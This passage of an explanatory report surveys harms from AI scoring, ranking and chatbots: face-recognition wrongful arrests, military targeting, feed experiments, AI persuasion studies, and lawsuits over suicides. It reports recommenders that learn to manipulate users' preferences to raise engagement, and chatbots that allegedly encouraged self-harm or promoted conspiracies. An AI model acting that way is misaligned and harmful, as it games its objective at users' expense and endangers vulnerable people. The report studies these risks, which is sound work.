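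ETS had never used the software on this test, and it ran no pilot and had no control group. The Home Office relied on the results for two years before it asked an expert how reliable they were. That expert estimated that well under 1% of those accused were innocent, or fewer than about 350 people. An expert working for the National Union of Students had earlier suggested that up to 2,000 people might be affected. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used, and neither could listen to many of the recordings.

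Cheating was probably common here, unlike fraud in the earlier example. The National Audit Office concluded that it happened on a large scale, and courts convicted 25 people of organising it, so most of the accusations may have been right. But so many people were accused that even with a small error rate, hundreds of innocent people could have lost their visas.

### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

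Face-recognition software compares a photograph with a database and returns the faces with the highest similarity scores. An "85% match" doesn't mean an 85% chance that the matched person is guilty. If the offender isn't in the database, the closest match is an innocent person who looks like them, and a larger database is likely to contain a closer lookalike.

Face recognition software gave that score to Jalil Richardson after a man sold a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), he spent 86 days in jail and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up.

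A line-up is a poor check on a face match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that a falsely matched person will look like the offender, because the software searches for similar faces, while police choose the other photographs to resemble the matched person. A witness is therefore likely to pick the person the software wrongly matched.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her lawsuit says that police in Fargo relied on a facial recognition match alone. Police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on her lawsuit. If that is right, the harm the match caused depended on which police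 force received it.

A written rule against relying on face recognition matches isn't enough to prevent wrongful arrests. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a rule when a detective used a match to accuse Alain Vizcay Osorio of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Osorio spent 15 days in custody, although he had been working in Nebraska at the time of the alleged crime. In November 2026 a federal judge let him sue the detective, ruling that the American constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

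In Britain, Home Office policy also requires officers to check every match and look for other evidence. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found some investigators didn't know this. Officers compared the images before arresting Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles from his home, and still held him for nearly 10 hours. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* gives the software's false positive rates as 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces.

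The ACLU knew of 15 such wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026. The true number may be higher, since an ACLU lawyer says police sometimes avoid recording their use of AI. We can't calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many searches police run.

London's police use face recognition differently, and apparently with fewer mistakes. Their cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and officers nearby can speak to anyone who triggers an alert. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 12 alerts, all correct, from about 18,000 faces scanned in Ilford on 6 January 2026. An earlier police report counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces, none of which led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That is about three false alerts per million faces, compared with 49,750 per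 million people in the fraud example. Eight of the 10 involved Black people, though the police say the sample is too small to show bias.

### Choosing military targets

The most detailed public evidence on AI in target selection concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's army reportedly used in Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked 37,000 people as suspects.

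The officers said a sample check had found Lavender right about 90% of the time, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes in a list of 37,000. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They also said that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. At that ratio, even a perfectly accurate label would lead to many civilian deaths.

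The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. The officers' accounts are detailed, but outsiders can't inspect the system or the records of its use.

### Why a human check often fails

Suppose a reviewer checks everyone flagged in the fraud example and correctly judges 90% of the honest people and 90% of the fraudsters. The number of honest people accused falls from 49,750 to 4,975, and the share of accused people who are guilty rises from 8% to 45%. This works only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. If the reviewer agrees with every flag, the share stays at 8%.

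Hoffmann describes two biases that make reviewers less independent. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and accurate than it is. Anchoring is the tendency to start from the machine's answer and not move far from it. She suggests both affected the listeners in the visa case, but they doubted 42% of the matches, which makes this less convincing.

Reviewers may also have good reasons not to disagree with a score. For example, some doctors follow NarxCare's opioid scores because they fear losing their licences, and they are much less likely to face questions for refusing a prescription than for writing one.

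Neither explanations of an AI system's output nor knowledge of AI reliably reduces these biases. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations sometimes made them worse. People who knew little about AI relied on it more, but people who knew a lot sometimes distrusted it too much and made less accurate decisions. Giving reviewers evidence the software didn't use is more promising. In Richardson's case, his time cards were more useful than another look at his face.

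### When a score helps

Scores can also improve decisions. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram for signs of cancer and highlighted suspicious areas. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, radiologists using AI had to do 44% fewer readings.

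Breast cancer is rare among the women screened, so screening has the same base-rate problem as the fraud example. But a suspicious mammogram leads to more tests, which usually show whether the suspicion was right. A false alarm can still mean weeks of fear and sometimes a needless biopsy. The researchers assigned women to the two groups at random, so they could measure what the software added. ETS and the Home Office had no such comparison when they acted on the voice matches.

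### Power, numbers and appeals

The worst outcomes in these cases came from what people did with the labels. The number of people who suffer also depends on how accurate the labels are and how many people are scored. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a clinic that tests 200 healthy people will worry about 10 of them unnecessarily, while a national agency can wrongly accuse tens of thousands.

Whether someone can undo a mistake depends heavily on whether they can appeal. Many people accused of cheating in the English test had no direct right of appeal and had to make a human rights claim instead. Some could appeal only after leaving Britain, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that such appeals didn't protect them adequately. By March 2019, people with invalid or questionable results had won about 40% of the initial appeals that courts had decided. A win didn't always establish innocence,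 since some people won because they had family in Britain. The Home Office studied the first 385 appeals it lost and found that 17% of the winners had proved their innocence, while in another 57% of cases nobody had proved that the person cheated.

An appeal can also come too late. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges against Lipps, she had lost her home and her car. The Arkansas case went better in one respect, because the lawsuit exposed a fault in the formula itself, so it could help people who had never complained. An agency is more likely to discover such faults if it tells people that software scored them, lets them see the facts it used, and delays any serious penalty until someone has heard their side.

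## How much can a ranking change people and public life?

A recommender selects what people see next but can't jail anyone or stop a payment, so any harm it does has to come through what people then believe, buy or do. The effect on any one person is usually hard to see, so researchers have looked for it with large experiments.

### How a feed gets its order

A feed like X's ranks candidate posts by a weighted total of the user's predicted reactions. The candidates include recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users liked. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The software records what the user does next, and engineers use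 those records to retrain the model that makes the predictions.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. The same user has a 5% chance of liking an angry post about immigration and a 4% chance of commenting on it. If a like is worth 1 point and a comment 2, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 and the angry post scores 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, so the photo comes first. If the company raises the comment weight to 10 and changes nothing else, the photo scores 0.30 and the angry post 0.45. The angry post comes first at any comment weight above 5.

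### A system that changes its own data

A recommender's outputs change its later inputs. It learns mainly from reactions to posts it selected, users pick up new interests from those posts, and people who write posts learn what gets attention. By contrast, AlphaZero's moves don't change the rules of Go, and a mammogram score doesn't change whether a woman has cancer.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can earn the same reward by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

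Whether training favours changing users depends partly on how far into the future it counts results. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of clicking on a gardening video and a 40% chance of clicking on a political one, and each political video shown raises the chance of a click on the next political one by 5 percentage points, up to 90%. A system trained only on the next click would show gardening videos and get about 10 clicks from 20 videos. A system trained on total clicks would do better by showing political videos, which would get about 15 clicks and make the user more political without anyone having told the system to do so.

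Krueger and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who weren't interested in the top article used the site less. The basic recommender learned only from the current click. In a second version, 20 recommenders ran side by side, and every 10 steps the software replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Predictions improved faster in the second version, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't benefit from changing readers' interests.

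Krueger and colleagues built the changes in interest into the simulation, so their results don't show how real readers behave. But companies do something similar to the second version when they test two rankings for a few weeks and keep the one that brings more people back. That comparison favors any lasting effect on users that increases their visits, even if both rankings learned only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving recommenders between copies of the site, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

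In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more. In their simulation, such a system pushed users towards the same preferences, and a system that considered only the next choice did so less strongly.

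Carroll and colleagues also propose a way to measure such changes before a company releases a recommender. They estimate how a user's preferences would develop with the recommender (u) and with random recommendations (s). If x is the item the user chooses at each step, the measure is

D = Σ (x · u − x · s).

The first product is the user's engagement with the item, and the second is what that engagement would have been if the user's preferences had developed without the recommender's influence. A large D suggests that the system got much of its engagement by changing users' preferences. This measure could also penalise a harmless change, such as coming to love jazz after a good recommendation.

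No published study seems to have demonstrated that a deployed recommender learned to change people's preferences because doing so increases engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. To demonstrate this kind of learning, researchers would have to show that a ranking changes preferences, that the change increases engagement, and that training favoured the ranking for this reason. Experiments on real feeds have mostly tested only whether a ranking changes preferences.

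### Experiments on real feeds

Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the tendency to like supporters of one's own party and dislike supporters of the other. Researchers often ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They report many effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile.

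During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to alter the feeds of people who agreed to take part. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that, on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Another experiment in the project removed reshared posts from people's feeds and also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

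In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing mostly posts from their own political side makes people more polarised. For three months, they cut the share of such content from 53.7% to 36.2% for about half of 23,377 Facebook users. They found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The users whose feeds were changed also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

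Milli and colleagues measured immediate reactions instead. For each of 806 users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of them without being told which feed each came from. Tweets picked by the ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 SD), and they made readers feel worse about that side (by 0.17 SD). Users also said they valued the ranking's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

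Asking users what they want wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the new feeds were less angry and less partisan. But they were less partisan mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged the feeds of X users in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The study was completed by 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer hostile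 posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is roughly as large as three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Both measurements are imprecise, and the warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, added news or showed political posts likely to interest both sides. On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees. The two most effective were one that added news from a range of sources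 and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting hostile ones.

These feeds also had drawbacks. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially if their feeds included extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so making a feed less polarising didn't have to reduce engagement there.

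Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking by paying 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. But when people who already used the ranked feed switched to the chronological one, their opinions didn't change measurably. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation.

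### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues suggest why switching a ranking on and switching it off had different effects. The ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed. If years of ranking have already shaped whom people follow, a few months without it may change little. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since they switched off a ranking that people were used to. But people in Gauthier and colleagues' study had chosen their original feeds themselves, so those who started with the chronological feed may have been easier to influence.

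The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds others, and a post from a like-minded source may have nothing to do with politics. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to polarise people. They also recruited people who saw at least some politics on X. About a third of the posts these people saw were political, compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user in 2020.

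Some attitudes seem easier to change than others. People may have built up their feelings about a party over decades but barely formed a view of a recent investigation. That would explain why Gauthier and colleagues found a change in opinions but none in polarisation. A bad mood after reading a tweet may not last. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were using X, but they found no significant effect on emotions in a survey after the experiment.

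Meta's involvement may not explain why the 2020 experiments found so little. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help and also found that switching a ranking off did almost nothing. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the 2020 project's outside evaluator, as saying that Meta "set the agenda", although Wagner also called the studies rigorous.

The studies disagree less than a list of significant and insignificant results suggests. Most of the effects Nyhan and colleagues estimated were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the average effect Stray and colleagues found was 0.027 SD. These effects are small, but they come from changing some people's feeds while nearly everyone else's stayed the same. If a company changed every feed, people might also see different posts from their friends, and politicians might learn to write differently. These experiments can't measure such effects, which could be much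 larger.

### Facebook in Myanmar

The strongest case that a social media feed can contribute to severe harm comes from Myanmar. In August 2017, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar in 2018 called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. It concluded that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission didn't establish how much violence the posts had caused, and it called for an independent investigation of this.

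Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, and published it later that year. BSR concluded that Facebook hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. BSR, too, considered the relationship between posts and violence poorly understood.

Ranking was only part of Facebook's role in Myanmar. Facebook also hosted pages run by soldiers and nationalist monks, whose followers could have seen their posts even in a chronological feed. It employed too few moderators who could read Burmese, and much Burmese text used a non-standard encoding that made hateful posts harder for software to detect. Local civil-society groups also complained about false warnings of imminent attacks that people forwarded to one another in September 2017. These spread through Facebook's Messenger, so they didn't depend on how the feed was ranked.

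Ranking could have made matters worse by showing hateful posts to more people, since such posts often attract comments and shares. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that this had happened. Measuring the effect would require comparing how many people saw the posts with how many would have seen them in a chronological feed, and neither the UN mission nor BSR did this. Myanmar is therefore much better evidence about the dangers of a weakly moderated social network than about the dangers of ranking alone.

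The American experiments don't show that ranking was harmless in Myanmar. Nyhan and colleagues suggest they found no effect partly because Facebook supplies only a small part of what most Americans read and hear. In Myanmar it supplied a much larger part, and the army was already prepared to use violence, so the same change in a feed could have far worse consequences there.

### Vaccine misinformation in Amazon's search

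A shop's ranking can also mislead people about their health. Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra audited Amazon by searching for vaccine-related products. They reported in 2021 that 10.47% of the results promoted health misinformation, and that Amazon ranked misleading products above ones that debunked the same claims. Amazon also recommended more misleading products to test accounts that clicked on such products than to test accounts that clicked on neutral or accurate ones.

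This audit isolates ranking better than the evidence from Myanmar does, because Amazon had both kinds of product and put the misleading ones higher. But the audit measured what Amazon showed to test accounts, so it doesn't establish how many customers bought a misleading book or refused a vaccine because of one. Some customers may have searched for such books because they already distrusted vaccines.

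Amazon presumably did not mean to discourage vaccination, but companies and users can also distort rankings deliberately. Hoffmann reports accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their rankings to favour their own products. She also describes how antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", so that Google's image search put them at the top of the results for that phrase.

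### Small effects on many people

A barely noticeable effect per person can add up to enough votes to decide a close election when it reaches millions of people. A 2010 experiment showed this with a message rather than a ranking. Facebook showed 61 million American users a message encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message led directly to about 60,000 extra votes and to another 280,000 through recipients' close friends, or about one extra vote for every 180 people who got the message.

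Small effects on many people don't always add up to severe harm. If a ranking annoys 10 million people for one minute each, the annoyance totals 19 years, but few people would consider it as bad as a single murder. Small effects are more worrying when a total decides the outcome, as in an election, or when they push a few people past a dangerous threshold.

Some people may also change by more than the average. The shift of 0.12 SD that Gauthier and colleagues found included a change of more than 5 percentage points, or about one person in 18, in the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable. Even if everyone moved by the same small amount, the number of people with extreme views could rise sharply. On a bell curve, about 13,500 of every 10 million people are more than 3 SD above the average. If everyone moved up by 0.12 SD, the number above the original cutoff would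 rise by nearly half, to about 19,900.

Nobody has shown that a ranking has this effect on political violence. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in support for partisan violence, but a sample the size of theirs would include only about 13 people that far from the average. An experiment would need to be much larger to detect a change in such a small group.

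## How much harm can text alone do?

A chatbot's answer, like a recommender's list, has no effect until someone reads it. The harm depends on what the reader does next. They might change their mind, hurt themselves, or use the text to hurt someone else. A recommender mostly chooses among things other people have made, while a language model can write something new for each reader and reply to their objections.

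### How a language model writes

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score based on the text so far. Software then turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the score of token i and T, the "temperature", controls how often unlikely tokens appear. The software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

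Suppose a user asks how many tablets to take, and the model scores "one" at 2, "two" at 1 and "four" at 0. If these are the only options and the temperature is 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of "four" to under 2%, but not to zero. If the software picks "four", the model continues from that word, so the rest of the answer may justify the wrong dose.

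In AlphaZero, ordinary code rules out every illegal move. Developers can't rule out harmful text this way, because nobody can list it all and the same sentence can help one reader and harm another. For example, a nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is fatal, but the same information could harm another reader. Instead, developers train models to refuse some requests and often add classifiers that check the conversation, which makes harmful text rarer.

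The training data widen the range of harm further because they cover subjects such as medicine, law, chemistry, fraud and grief. If holding a conversation requires general ability, as some researchers argue, developers can't easily remove knowledge of these subjects and keep a good chatbot. A chatbot's possible harms are therefore harder to list than a driverless car's, because they include the results of most things people do on bad advice.

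### Persuasion in a single conversation

AI models are now better than skilled people at changing minds in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

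| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

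The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its influence fell by about four points, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is some evidence that limiting outputs reduces harm. But the restricted model was still as persuasive as the coached champion debaters, and a company could run thousands of copies of it at once.

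Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans, and found that the models could substantially raise or lower belief in them. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. The output interface was the same in each case, so the difference came from the models' training and instructions.

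Models can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers followed up with people from the first three experiments, usually about ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

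### Why covert persuasion did so little

People in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes discussing one issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

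Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes/no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

Two studies give no sign that disclosing an AI's intent to persuade makes it more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably change its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories, while stopping it from using facts and counterarguments greatly reduced the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), however, found that disclosing an intent to persuade reduced persuasion on all 60 issues tested.

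A more likely explanation is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to present its arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. If covert arguments worked as well as open ones once people received them, one participant in 11 receiving the equivalent of a full conversation would produce roughly the observed result. The effect of the open conversation may also have had less time to fade before the researchers measured it.

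Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. But in a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users before the November 2026 US elections, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. After users shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The study didn't test whether the recommendations were biased.

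The same article cites a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for information about the elections. If all of them had a one-sided conversation that moved them by 21 points, average opinion would move by about 1.7 points. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but the estimate assumes that a company or an attacker made the chatbot argue for one side and that votes are as easy to change as views on an economic policy.

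Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong persuasive effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world. But an effect of one or two points would be hard to notice without an experiment, so the lack of visible effects is better evidence against mass conversion than against small shifts. Lower costs could also bring real-world effects closer to those in studies. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

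### Self-harm and delusion

Death is the most severe harm people have blamed on text-only use. In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025.

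More suits followed in 2026. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say that ChatGPT moved from discussing Stoic philosophy with him to presenting suicide in a harmful way. They say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and it alerted nobody (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). They also say that police found no history of mental illness and considered his conversations with the chatbot a contributing factor. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations representing the family, filed two other suits on the same day. The plaintiffs in those suits survived, and allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

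Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan to stop taking her epilepsy medicine within 25 days and told her not to tell a doctor. According to the complaint, the medical examiner recorded her death in February 2026 as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the allegations are unproven and that her neurologist said he wouldn't have considered taking her off the drug. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model she used, GPT-4o, which critics considered too agreeable.

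Chat logs can show what a model wrote, but a court also has to decide whether the person would have died anyway. A lonely or desperate person may talk to a chatbot more because they are already in danger. The text could still have made things worse. The strongest evidence that it did would be a specific change, such as a new plan or a decision not to seek help, that first appeared in the chatbot's replies.

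OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of how common such conversations are. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot.

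These numbers measure how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not how many it harms. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, 800 million users would include about 72,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. We therefore can't tell from a few dozen lawsuits whether chatbots raise or lower the total. But even a small effect would matter, because a 1% change would mean about 720 more or fewer deaths a year.

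Experiments on ordinary users have found much milder effects. In a study of 625 American ChatGPT users, researchers paid one group to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and another to avoid them for a day. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* reports that the two-week group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, but researchers detected no change in general wellbeing. A fifth of the participants dropped out, and the effect on loneliness was smaller than the study was designed to detect. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, so the study provides little evidence about people who confide in it during a crisis.

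### Helping people who mean harm

A model can also help a reader who already intends to hurt someone. The worst plausible case is a biological attack, so researchers have run controlled trials to test whether models help beginners with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

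Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

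Models helped far more when the task was to produce an answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered difficult biology questions and solved problems on a computer, with no laboratory work. Beginners with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and often beat experts who worked without models.

Together, the trials suggest that in mid-2025 people still needed practical skill to turn a good answer into a working experiment. This need for skill protects people less as models get better at detecting a beginner's mistakes and explaining how to fix them. Developers already treat newer models as riskier. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to pass questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model.

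Influence campaigns need less practical skill, but they need an audience. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that they presented as leaks. They also set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the claims became prominent enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names, but their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

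Both campaigns did best when they gained credibility from an institution or publication that appeared real. ChatGPT reduced the work of writing, but people still had to run the centre and place the articles. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it finds, and operators can switch to models that run on their own computers.

Some lawsuits concern violence against one or a few people. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but Hindustan Times reports that prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Attackers also use language models to break into computers, mostly by running the models as agents with tools.

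### Counting the human steps

In all of these cases, at least one person acts between the model's output and the harm. Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining “Killer AI”*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, propose using the number of such steps to decide responsibility. They call each step a "reaction". A reaction depends on what came before it, requires a decision by someone outside the AI system, and can't be combined with another reaction. A system is directly responsible if

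number of reactions < threshold,

where the threshold rises with the severity of the possible harm. They rank severity in four categories: harm to one or a few people, harm to many, death of one or a few, and death of many.

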